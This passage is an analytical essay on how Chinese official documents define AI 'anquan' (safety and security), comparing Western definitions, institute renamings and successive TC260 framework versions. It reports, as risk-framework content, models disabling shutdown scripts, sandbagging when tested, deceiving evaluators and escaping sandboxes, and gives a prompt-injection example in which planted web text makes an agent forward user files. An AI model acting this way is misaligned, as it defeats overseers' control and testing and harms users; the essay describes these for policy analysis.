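# What China means officially by "AI safety", and how differing definitions affect international negotiations

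## What "AI safety" means in English, and who speaks officially for China

"AI safety" is the usual English translation of 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*), the phrase Chinese officials use when they discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence. "AI security" is equally correct, because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Chinese laws, standards and speeches use the phrase for matters as different as people losing control of an AI system and the political content of a chatbot's answers. English speakers use "AI safety" for a different set of problems, and they disagree about which problems belong in it. The difference matters because China, the United States and many other governments now negotiate about AI risks, and whatever they agree has to exist in both languages.

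China's president and Party leader, Xi Jinping (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that China was improving its laws and ethical rules to 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控. This can be translated as "ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable", but 安全 can also mean "secure". The official English version has "safe, secure and controllable", which uses both words and omits "reliable" (可靠, *kekao*). Earlier in the speech, the translators translated 安全可控 as "secure and controllable".

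*Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a survey of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan on this Party formula. He says that when the Party used it in the past, it mostly meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, and not whether AI systems were technically safe. If so, "secure" is the better translation. It is less clear that this reading still fits Xi's sentence, because in the same speech he also called for measures against loss of control.

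### Safety and security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. Safety concerns unintended harm, such as a medical model misreading an X-ray because of a flaw in the image, while security concerns harm from an adversary, such as someone who poisons the model's training data or steals the patients' records.

They explain the difference with a message *m* that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, S = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the message. Bob computes the checksum of the message he receives, *m*′, and if CRC(*m*′) differs from S, he knows that something went wrong. The checksum catches accidental errors but doesn't stop Eve, who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. To guard against her, Alice needs a code that also depends on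 a secret key, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), which Eve cannot produce without *k*. Bob gets a wrong message in both cases, but accidents and attacks require different protections.

Accidents and attacks also differ statistically. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a failure that occurs once in a million times in ordinary use may occur every time when an attacker controls the input. Engineers can therefore estimate many accident risks from past data, but for attacks they prefer to analyse the worst case.

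Qi and colleagues draw the line slightly differently. They define safety as protecting the world from the system, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. This usually gives the same answer as the test of intent, but not for misuse. If someone gets a chatbot to help with a nerve agent, the case counts as security under the test of intent because that person is an adversary. Under Qi and colleagues' definition it counts as safety, because the system is the source of harm to the world. This difference matters because misuse is a large part of what governments worry about.

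The theft of model weights can be both a security and a safety problem. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. Lin and colleagues list model theft under security, which seems right because the cause is a thief rather than a malfunction. But the thief can then run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the people who get hurt may have no connection to the theft. Qi and colleagues describe this kind of chain in general terms, with a security failure leading to harm in the outside world that falls under safety. If one ministry handled "AI security" and another "AI safety", each would be responsible for only part of the same incident.

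An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for its user with tools such as a web browser, and an attack that misleads one with hidden instructions is even harder to classify. In an attack that researchers call prompt injection, a stranger plants text on a web page telling the agent to forward the user's files, and the agent does so. Lin and colleagues class this as a security breach because there is an attacker. But the attacker did not have to break into anything, because the agent read the page as its user wanted and failed to distinguish the user's instructions from someone else's text. Lin and colleagues also concede that an overly trusting model has an alignment problem, which they count as a safety weakness. Qi and colleagues note that even the presence of an attacker can be a matter of degree, since some people feed hostile input to a model out of curiosity or for fun, as users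 did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

The distinction between safety and security is useful for sorting causes and remedies but rather poor for sorting incidents, so a Chinese text that uses one word for both is less odd than it may seem to an English reader. Blurring the two can still cause problems. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" rules and mean security as well, without saying so, while policymakers read the phrase narrowly. The rules then omit security, although nobody decided to leave it out. In nuclear energy, governments separated safety, which covers accidents, from security, which covers malicious acts, and the treaties and information-sharing practices for each developed separately.

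### The narrow and the wide meaning

Lin and colleagues trace the broad use of "AI safety" to debates that gained prominence in the mid-2000s about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that would match people at nearly all mental tasks. The worry was that such a system might harm humanity without any human attacker. A narrow research meaning grew out of these debates, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse (such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks) and alignment, which means making a model act in line with human intentions. Concordia AI, a consultancy that follows Chinese work in this field, uses roughly this meaning in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The report excludes the protection of weights, data and buildings, which it calls "AI security", and notes that 人工智能安全 includes both safety and security.

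Researchers never fully agreed even on the narrow meaning. According to Qi and colleagues, a well-known 2016 research agenda concentrated on accidents and treated security as a neighbouring field, while a later agenda included many security problems in safety. They also note that at least one writer from the security field regards safety as part of security.

The wide meaning adds harms that AI systems already cause in ordinary use, including biased decisions, loss of privacy, false information and danger to children. People who use it may also accept the catastrophic risks, but they object to a definition of "safe" that a system could satisfy while discriminating against job applicants. The US AI Safety Institute faced this argument early. Qi and colleagues describe a panel of the National AI Advisory Committee at which some speakers feared the definition was expanding too far, and others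 replied that no one could meet safety goals without the wider scope.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is probably the best source for a current definition with some authority. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Its glossary defines the safety of an AI system as its "being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It defines security more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. Misuse therefore falls under safety, unlike in the distinction Lin and colleagues drew. The glossary also defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

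This definition is wide, because "harm" has no qualifier. The scope of the work is narrower. The 2025 edition also dealt with bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, and for 2026 Bengio and colleagues cut these in favour of "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly so as to complement a new scientific panel at the United Nations. They kept chapters on jobs and on human autonomy, which many researchers who use the narrow meaning would not file under safety. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, goes in another direction and calls AI safety for India and the Global South "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness". (The word he is explaining turns up in the explanation.)

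The published list of governments that nominated panel members includes China but not the United States. China's inclusion is little evidence that it agrees with the text, because the panel gave only technical feedback. No government has bound itself to the glossary, and according to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent any government's views.

### How Britain and the United States changed their words

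Governments have meanwhile been moving away from the word "safety". On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the serious risks the institute would study: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same press release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change".

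Both statements can be true only if the institute had never worked much on bias, and Kyle claimed this ten days later. In a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the new name better matched the team's existing priorities and that other parts of his department would deal with bias and discrimination. But when the institute opened in November 2023, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. Britain therefore did narrow the institute's stated purpose, whatever the staff had been doing day to day.

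The risks Britain kept in scope are more relevant to talks with China than those it dropped. Kyle told Parliament that the danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and he called the institute critical to dealing with it. Under the definitions of Lin and colleagues, a model that causes harm without an attacker is a pure safety problem, but in Britain it now comes under an institute with "Security" in its name. Protection of children, which people usually link to the wide meaning of safety, survived the narrowing because Britain treats AI-generated abuse images as a crime.

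In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre's listed tasks include conducting evaluations focused on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assessing adversaries' AI systems, looking for backdoors and foreign influence in them, and defending American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. The word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name, and the statement does not mention loss of control or bias.

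Observers disagreed about how much this changed. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. A statement MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". There is evidence for both views. The centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and it still makes voluntary testing agreements with AI companies, as the old institute did with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. But its job of defending American companies against foreign rules has little to do with safety in any of the senses above. "Demonstrable" is also an awkward standard for a risk like loss of control, because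 much of the concern is about systems that do not exist yet.

The West has several definitions of AI safety, and two of them changed in 2025. Lin and colleagues count bias as a safety issue but not deliberate attacks. The 2026 international report includes misuse and leaves out bias. Britain studies both misuse and uncontrolled models, and calls all of it security. The United States tests for misuse, avoids the word "safety" and adds competition with foreign AI. Usage varies even within the US government. Qi and colleagues mention that NIST's risk framework treats safety and security as separate qualities of trustworthy AI, and that a National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on adversaries. The concern these definitions come closest to sharing is AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons.

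### Who speaks for China

In China, different official speakers use the same word. The Party centre, meaning Xi and the Central Committee of the Communist Party, sets the direction for everyone else. The State Council, China's cabinet, runs the ministries under Premier Li Qiang, and the Foreign Ministry under Wang Yi presents China's position abroad. Concordia AI records Li discussing "red lines" for AI at Davos in January 2024 and Wang, at that year's session of the legislature, naming AI safety as one of three things to ensure.

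The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has day-to-day authority over AI products. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes it as both the country's main online censorship office and an AI regulator, and says companies need its review before they can offer generative AI to the public. If China ever blocked a model on safety grounds, the CAC would probably make the decision. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, sets the detailed requirements. According to China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), the committee's job under the CAC is to turn top-level cybersecurity policy into something industry can follow.

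State media are officially owned, but their wording is much less official. Xinhua, the state news agency, and the newspaper China Daily publish much of the English that foreigners read about Chinese AI policy, but an editor's choice between "safety" and "security" is weak evidence of what the government means. Experts quoted in state media call for the same care. China Daily (2025) reported a commentary by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who wrote that TC260's updated safety framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The commentary appeared on the CAC's website, so the regulator presumably did not object to it, but that does not make it the regulator's definition.

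Wang's laboratory is one of a group of state-linked institutes that foreigners often meet first. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* highlights several others: CAICT, a think tank within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that tests AI models; the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; and an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University, whose leaders are well connected to policymakers. Researchers at these institutes also write with foreign colleagues. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference, had contributors from CAICT, the Beijing Academy and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Such people may influence policy, but they do not announce it.

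Some of these bodies exist partly for a foreign audience, and their names reflect this. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 and describes itself as a counterpart to the safety institutes elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment paper gives its Chinese name as 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally "China AI Development and *Anquan* Research Network", which puts development before safety, the reverse of the English order. An earlier "Chinese AI Safety Network" had a website only in English, which *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cited as one reason to doubt its importance within China.

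### How much weight each text carries

An official Chinese text's political authority depends on how close it is to the Party leadership, and its legal authority depends on whether companies or officials have to obey it. A text can have one without the other. A speech by Xi has the most political authority but no legal authority. Lower-level officials will quote it and base policy on it, but it places no legal obligations on developers.

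Party decisions rank next. The most relevant is the resolution of the Central Committee's Third Plenum in July 2024, which included a commitment to set up a supervision system for 人工智能安全. The China Studies Centre's *Third Plenum of the 20th Central Committee* describes the usual sequence, with a short communiqué on 18 July followed by the full resolution on 21 July. Publishing houses under the Party's propaganda and organisation departments then issued a study guide to help people understand and implement the resolution, which Interpret: China's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance* excerpts in translation. Even a commitment at this level can be slow to take effect. Three months after the plenum, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* could find no sign that the supervision system existed.

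Laws have the strongest legal force. On 28 October 2025 the standing committee of the national legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding an article on AI. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) summarises it as supporting basic research and infrastructure and calling for stronger ethical standards and risk monitoring. This general wording leaves lower-ranking texts to define most of what *anquan* covers.

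Standards supply much of that content. National standards numbered GB are mandatory, and those numbered GB/T are recommended. The main standard for generative AI services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025. It may have more influence than "recommended" suggests, because companies need the CAC's approval anyway. But CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, found it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so fast. The standard's predecessor, TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), was a technical document, which ranks below a national standard. This difference in rank can affect which risks are included. TC260 mentioned long-term risks such as AI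 deception while drafting the technical document, but left them out of the first draft of the national standard.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, first published in September 2024, is voluntary. Its risk list is broader than that of the standards, and foreign readers quote it often, perhaps more than its status warrants. Diplomatic initiatives, such as the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), impose no duties on Chinese companies, but they are good evidence of what China wants to tell other governments. They are also connected to domestic policy. The English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025) confirms that TC260 wrote its framework expressly to implement an earlier initiative of this kind.

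The table lists the levels in order and shows how official or outside translators put *anquan* into English at each one. BNN Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) gives one of two competing translations of the term in the Party decision.

| Text | Force inside China | English used for *anquan* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech by Xi (July 2026) | Political direction, no legal force | "safe", "secure", "safety and security" |
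| Party decision (July 2024) | Officials must carry it out | "security" in BNN Bloomberg, "safety" in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* |
| Law (amended October 2025) | Legally binding | "safe" and "security" in the same Xinhua report |
| National standard (2025) | GB mandatory, GB/T recommended | "safety" in the CSET translation |
| Technical document (2024) | Guidance, below a national standard | "security" in the title by TC260 |
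| Framework (2024) | Voluntary | "safety" in the title, "security" in the first principle |
| Diplomatic initiative (2025) | No duties for companies | "safety", also "safe, and secure" |

Neither English word belongs to a particular level. To know what *anquan* covers in a Chinese text, a reader has to look at the risks the text lists and at who would have to act on them. International talks are further complicated because the Foreign Ministry presents the texts at the bottom of the table to other governments, while the CAC and TC260 decide what *anquan* requires of a Chinese developer.

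## What official Chinese documents include under AI safety

### The doctrine behind the word

*Anquan* was already a central word in Chinese politics when officials began to apply it to AI. On 15 April 2014, Xi told the first meeting of the Party's Central National Security Commission that China should follow a "holistic national security concept" (总体国家安全观, *zongti guojia anquan guan*). He listed eleven fields of national security, including politics, the military, the economy, culture, science and technology, information and ecology. The National Security Law of 2015 made this concept law. Under Article 3, the purpose of national security work is the people's security, and its foundation is political security, which means protecting Party rule and the political system.

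Under this doctrine, almost any serious effect of AI can become an *anquan* matter. Xi's list includes the economy and culture, so *anquan* can include lost jobs and a chatbot's remarks about history, which English speakers would probably treat as matters of labour policy and media regulation.

The opening principles of TC260's AI framework refer to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a phrase from Chinese diplomacy that Xi presented at an Asian summit in Shanghai in May 2014. They do not name the domestic doctrine, which is easier to recognise in the framework's risk lists, where TC260 raises concerns about "ideological security", "economic security" and "public health security".

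The principles contain a second official formula, 发展和安全并重 (*fazhan he anquan bingzhong*), "equal emphasis on development and security". TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the current version, still includes it but calls innovative development the "first task" (第一要务) in the same sentence, so the emphasis is not quite equal. One practical result is the regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out products under supervision. The state broadcaster's website, 央广网, reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said sandboxes give AI innovation room for error. Sheehan and Singer (2025) judged in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that China was giving development more weight than risk in both its statements and its actions.

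The third formula, 安全可控 (*anquan kekong*, "secure and controllable"), is harder to define because it has had two meanings. The National Security Law requires it of core network technologies and critical infrastructure, where it mostly concerns who controls the technology. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, used it the same way in a 2018 white paper on 人工智能安全. The paper calls for "secure and controllable development" of sensors, smart chips and basic algorithms, so that foreign suppliers no longer have a "stranglehold" on China's AI industry (English excerpts in DigiChina's *Translation*, 2019).

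By 2026 the formula also covered human control of AI. 确保安全可控, "ensure [that AI is] secure and controllable", is a guiding principle of version 3.0, and the official announcement repeats it, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) on Xinhua's website, 新华网. In the preface, TC260 asks whether the speed and direction of AI progress might exceed what people can foresee and control. Matt Sheehan's reading of the formula as mainly about sovereign control therefore fits the 2018 white paper well but version 3.0 only in part.

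### Version 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, published on 9 September 2024, has 26 risk entries. Thirteen are "inherent" risks (内生安全风险), which come from the technology itself, and thirteen are risks from its application. TC260 proposes technical measures for each group of risks, governance measures for the whole field, and guidelines for developers, service providers and users.

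The inherent risks concern models and algorithms, data, and AI systems. Under models and algorithms, TC260 lists outputs that nobody can explain, bias, poor performance in unfamiliar conditions, model theft and tampering, invented facts, and inputs designed by an attacker to mislead the model. Lin and colleagues would call some of these safety problems and others security problems, depending on whether there is an adversary. TC260 groups them by where the risk arises, so accidents and attacks appear together.

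The last inherent risk is "supply chain security". TC260 warns that certain countries may use "unilateral coercive measures", such as export restrictions, to cut off chips, software and tools. It names no country, but most readers will take this to mean the United States. The main Chinese framework therefore counts American chip controls, which Washington defends on national security grounds, as an AI *anquan* risk.

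TC260 divides the application risks into four groups:

- **Cyberspace risks** include false or illegal content that threatens "ideological security", unlabelled AI output, fake faces or voices that fool identity checks, and automated cyberattacks. Officials who paste work secrets into a chatbot are in this group too, as are security flaws that pass from a foundation model to products built on it.
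- **Real-world risks** are failures in fields such as finance, energy and transport, the use of AI for crime, and help for non-experts who want to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.
- **Cognitive risks** are "information cocoons", in which people see only what suits them, and "cognitive warfare", which includes fake news and social media bots that interfere in another country's internal affairs.
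- **Ethical risks** are discrimination and a widening "intelligence divide" between regions, challenges to the traditional social order, and AI that becomes uncontrollable.

English speakers who use "AI safety" in its wide sense would recognize much of this, since that sense also covers bias, privacy and false information. They would not expect to find ideological security, supply cut-offs, or changing views on fertility, which TC260 mentions under the social order.

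Loss of control is the last of the 26 entries and is one sentence long. TC260 writes that AI might in future acquire external resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". Despite the dramatic wording, the risk looks like an afterthought because it is listed as an ethical problem, after discrimination and risks to the social order.

TC260 also proposes little for this entry. It has two specific measures on weapons. Developers should keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training set, and they should be able to trace how customers use a system. For ethical risks, it recommends filtering data and checking outputs to prevent discrimination, plus emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. The emergency controls might help against an AI system that resists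 its operators, but TC260 did not design them for that case. A governance measure more relevant to that case would register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" exceed a certain threshold, though TC260 gives no number, according to the copy of the text in a public database of AI policies, AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024).

### What version 2.0 added and what it moved

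TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, together with China's national computer emergency response centre. It kept the overall structure and added detail to each part, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards. The main changes were these:

- **A third class of risk.** "Derivative" risks (衍生安全风险) are the effects of AI use on society at large. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes entries on falling demand for labour, on data centres' use of electricity, land and water, and on emotional dependence on human-like AI products.
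- **A fifth principle.** "Trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控) joined the four principles of version 1.0.
- **An appendix on trustworthy AI.** According to Sheehan and Singer, human control is at the top of its list, and people are to keep the final decision at critical stages.
- **Risk grading.** Regulators in each sector are to grade an AI system by its level of intelligence, the nature of its application and the scale of its use.
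- **Open models.** TC260 warned that flaws in an open foundation model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models".

Version 1.0 of TC260's framework has only two classes of risk, although Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as having three, including derivative risks. The mistake is understandable, because some of the derivative risks in the later version came from version 1.0's list of ethical risks. The passages on the traditional social order and on AI seeking power are nearly the same in both versions.

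Chinese commentators nevertheless presented the treatment of loss of control as the main novelty. According to Jiang, the Shanghai researcher Wang Yingchun called the change a "major leap" in governance logic because the aim was now to keep technology under human control, not only to prevent risks. But the risk entry itself barely changed, adding only the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual glossary by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), quotes the version in 2.0: AI may make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire resources, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humanity for control.

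The changes around the entry were larger, with loss of control now having its own principle and its own countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer mention circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and Tsinghua CISS quotes a requirement that developers regularly test for loss of control. Wang's description is therefore too strong for the list of risks but about right for the principles and countermeasures.

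Version 2.0 also uses 失控 (*shikong*), "loss of control", for a danger that can arise even when the AI system does exactly what its user wants. One entry concerns "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. TC260 explains that models learn some weapons science from their training data and that terrorists could extract it with the help of search tools. In this case, governments lose control over who has dangerous knowledge, a risk that English-speaking researchers would call misuse. Version 1.0 had a similar entry under the heading of dual-use items.

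Tsinghua CISS notes that Chinese literature has no established definition of *shikong* ("loss of control") for AI. Its own proposed definition covers any system that fails to operate in line with human objectives, or that people cannot effectively oversee. A badly designed delivery robot could meet the first condition, so it is risky to measure a Chinese text's concern about runaway AI by counting how often the term appears.

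It is also unclear how Chinese leaders rank the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer point out that concern about politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs secondary, and they did not expect this to change. We can infer from a risk's inclusion in the framework that TC260 recognises it, but little about what the CAC would do if two risks required different policies.

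### Version 3.0 and the binding rules

TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. It kept the three classes of risk but changed much of what was in them. It added groups for AI agents and for "embodied" AI such as robots, and an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, explained the change in an interview with state television by saying that what agents do online now affects the physical world (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026).

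The most important change for the meaning of *anquan* is probably a new entry among the inherent model risks, "behaviour that deviates from expectations" (行为偏离预期). TC260 writes that a model may break rules to complete a task, obtain system permissions without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box below the entry gives examples from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script and kept working. Others lowered their performance when they noticed a test. In some cases, models trying to improve a test score escaped their isolated environment and broke into real outside systems.

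Version 1.0 mentioned loss of control as a future risk at the end of its ethics list. Version 3.0 lists part of it as a present technical fault, alongside hallucinations and weak safeguards. TC260 still describes escape from human control as a possible derivative risk, and adds in the preface that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升), in which AI helps make better AI. Version 3.0 also has an entry on agents that launch cyberattacks nobody ordered because an attack helps them finish a legitimate task.

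TC260 also rewrote some of the principles. In version 1.0 it promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights, in that order. Version 3.0 lists the public's rights first, then the public interest and national security, and adds the survival and development of humanity. The new order may simply run from smaller to larger scale. But TC260 also cut a line about safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests" from the opening principles, and in the opening paragraph it now calls for research into common norms for catastrophic risks. It still complains about export controls and classes them as an inherent risk.

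Version 3.0 is voluntary like its predecessors, but Wen called it a benchmark that regulators may use when they oversee companies, which could give it some force in practice. Entries in the framework can also turn into standards quickly. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 drafted a plan for AI safety standards four months after version 1.0, and that the plan's standards for labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025.

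China issues binding rules on particular risks separately. Its interim measures on human-like AI interaction services took effect in mid-July 2026, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a national engineering centre, 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. TC260 had warned about emotional dependence on such products ten months earlier, in version 2.0. The warning may not have led to the measures, since the CAC oversees both TC260 and the companies and could have had the idea first. Still, a concern that English speakers would hardly call "security" went from a voluntary list to a legal duty in less than a year.

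### Where translators chose one word

The 2018 white paper shows how much a translator's choice can affect the impression a text gives. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, titled it "Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper". "Security" suits many of the risks CAICT lists, such as backdoors, data tampering, and threats to military and "political system security", but it suits others badly. CAICT begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the 2017 Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines for beneficial AI, and the translation says people have long wondered how to make AI "more secure and ethical". Asimov's first law is that a robot may not injure a human being, which most English writers would call safety.

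CAICT's definition also includes the use of AI to provide security, which neither English term normally covers. Besides reducing the risks of AI and setting up a system to manage them, CAICT wants to promote AI in cybersecurity and public safety. The applications it names include "information censorship" and "public opinion monitoring". Under this definition, a tool that helps officials censor the internet contributes to AI *anquan*. TC260 did not include this use of AI in its framework's risk classes, although version 1.0 recommended research on technology to detect cognitive warfare.

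TC260 supplied its own English version of the framework and used "safety" in the title, but two days after the release of version 1.0, China Daily (2024) called it a framework on "artificial intelligence security". TC260's own wording is also inconsistent. The title and most headings use only "safety", but one chapter is headed "Safety and security risks".

The table gives examples from four texts. The examples for version 2.0 come from the Chinese and English passages that Tsinghua CISS quotes. Those for version 3.0 come from the interview with Wen, which 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site, reposted in Chinese as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

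| Text | Chinese | English | Does the context settle it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White paper (2018) | 人工智能安全 | "AI security" (DigiChina) | No, it covers faults, attacks and the use of AI for policing |
| Framework 1.0 (2024) | 人工智能安全 | "AI safety" (TC260), "AI security" (China Daily) | No, faults and attacks are in the same list |
| Framework 1.0 (2024) | 发展和安全并重 | "development and security" (TC260) | Mostly, because the formula is about national policy |
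| Framework 2.0 (2025) | 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, reliable, and controllable" (Tsinghua CISS) | Yes, safety, because the passage is about human control |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | 和平安全 | "peace and security" (Tsinghua CISS) | Yes, security, because the threat is terrorists with weapons |
| Interview on 3.0 (2026) | 供应链安全 | "supply chain safety" (China Daily) | Yes, security, so the translation is wrong or at least odd |

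The word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". Context usually makes clear which is meant when the word is attached to something specific, such as a supply chain or human control over a machine. It does not for 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*) itself, which is the phrase in the documents' titles and the one diplomats are most likely to use.

Some writers use both "safety" and "security" rather than choose between them. The American translators at CSET describe China's standards for generative AI as "safety- and security-related". Wu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*, write "security & safety" and shorten it to "SS", as if it were one term. Using both words is accurate for a whole document, but it doesn't show which sense applies in a given sentence. The two are also easily mixed, as in an article from China's state centre for evaluating IT security,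 Gui Changni's (桂畅旎, 2024) *人工智能内生安全治理及发展趋势研究*. Its English abstract uses both words in one sentence, which says that AI "Safety governance" must follow "endogenous security characteristics". The Chinese sentence has 安全 in both places, and nothing in it suggests a change of meaning.

### An accident of language or a doctrine?

One explanation for the breadth of the Chinese documents is that the everyday word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". On this view, TC260's list is long because the word is broad, and foreigners should not read a political programme into it. The other explanation is that the breadth follows from the holistic national security concept, which tells officials to look for *anquan* problems in every field. For negotiators, a good glossary should solve most of the problem if it is only linguistic, but China will not give up a doctrine because the two sides have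 agreed on translations.

The linguistic explanation works well for accidents and attacks. TC260 uses one word for protection against both, so it has little reason to separate hallucinations from backdoors, and it does not. Chinese researchers who do divide the field often divide it differently. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia (贾), Zhang (张) and colleagues, 2025) splits the risks of large language models into inherent and application *anquan*, as TC260 did in version 1.0. Journalists often call one of the co-authors, Fang Binxing, the father of the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering the internet. His background would make him familiar with adversaries, but he and his colleagues apparently found the origin of a risk more useful for this purpose than anybody's intent.

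But Chinese writers can distinguish safety from security. In nuclear energy, 核安全 (*he anquan*) means preventing accidents and 核安保 (*he anbao*) means protecting against theft and sabotage, and the Chinese publications of the International Atomic Energy Agency distinguish between the two. In computing, 网络安全 (*wangluo anquan*) means cybersecurity. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) contrasts 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*) with "traditional" network and data security and says that AI risks take more varied forms and are harder to test for. So the think tank behind the 2018 white paper now treats AI *anquan* as a separate subject, but has not divided it into safety and security.

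A suffix can also narrow the meaning of *anquan*. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in October 2023, calls for improving the 安全性 (*anquanxing*) of AI technology along with its reliability, controllability and fairness, as quoted in CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024). The suffix 性 turns *anquan* into a quality of the technology, like "safeness", which excludes things like political stability. The word still covers both resistance to accidents and resistance to attack.

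Chinese national security scholars also sometimes use anquan (安全) in the sense of "safety". *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) is by Weng Chunlu (翁春露), a doctoral student of national security policy at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. It uses Chernobyl as its model for an AI disaster, and its proposed remedies include safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundancy, which are engineering measures against accidents. The National Social Science Fund paid for the research as part of a project on China's national security law, so the article is also evidence that Chinese scholars count accidents among national security problems.

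The linguistic explanation is weakest for the entries that foreign readers find strangest. German also has one word, *Sicherheit*, for safety and security, but that alone would not lead a German standards committee to treat another country's export controls as a risk inherent in AI. A shared word also doesn't explain "ideological security" in version 1.0 or "political system security" in CAICT's white paper. These entries look like the work of officials who started from the fields of national security and asked what AI could do to each. The institution probably matters too, since TC260 is a cybersecurity committee under a regulator that also censors the internet.

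Xi's security concept dates from 2014, so it can't explain changes between 2024 and 2026. Under it, TC260 could include almost anything, but the risks added in version 3.0, such as models disabling their shutdown scripts, came from reports of what AI systems had begun to do. TC260 classes both that entry and the one on chip supplies as inherent *anquan* risks, although a translator could correctly use "safety" for the first and "security" for the second.

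## Political content rules as safety requirements

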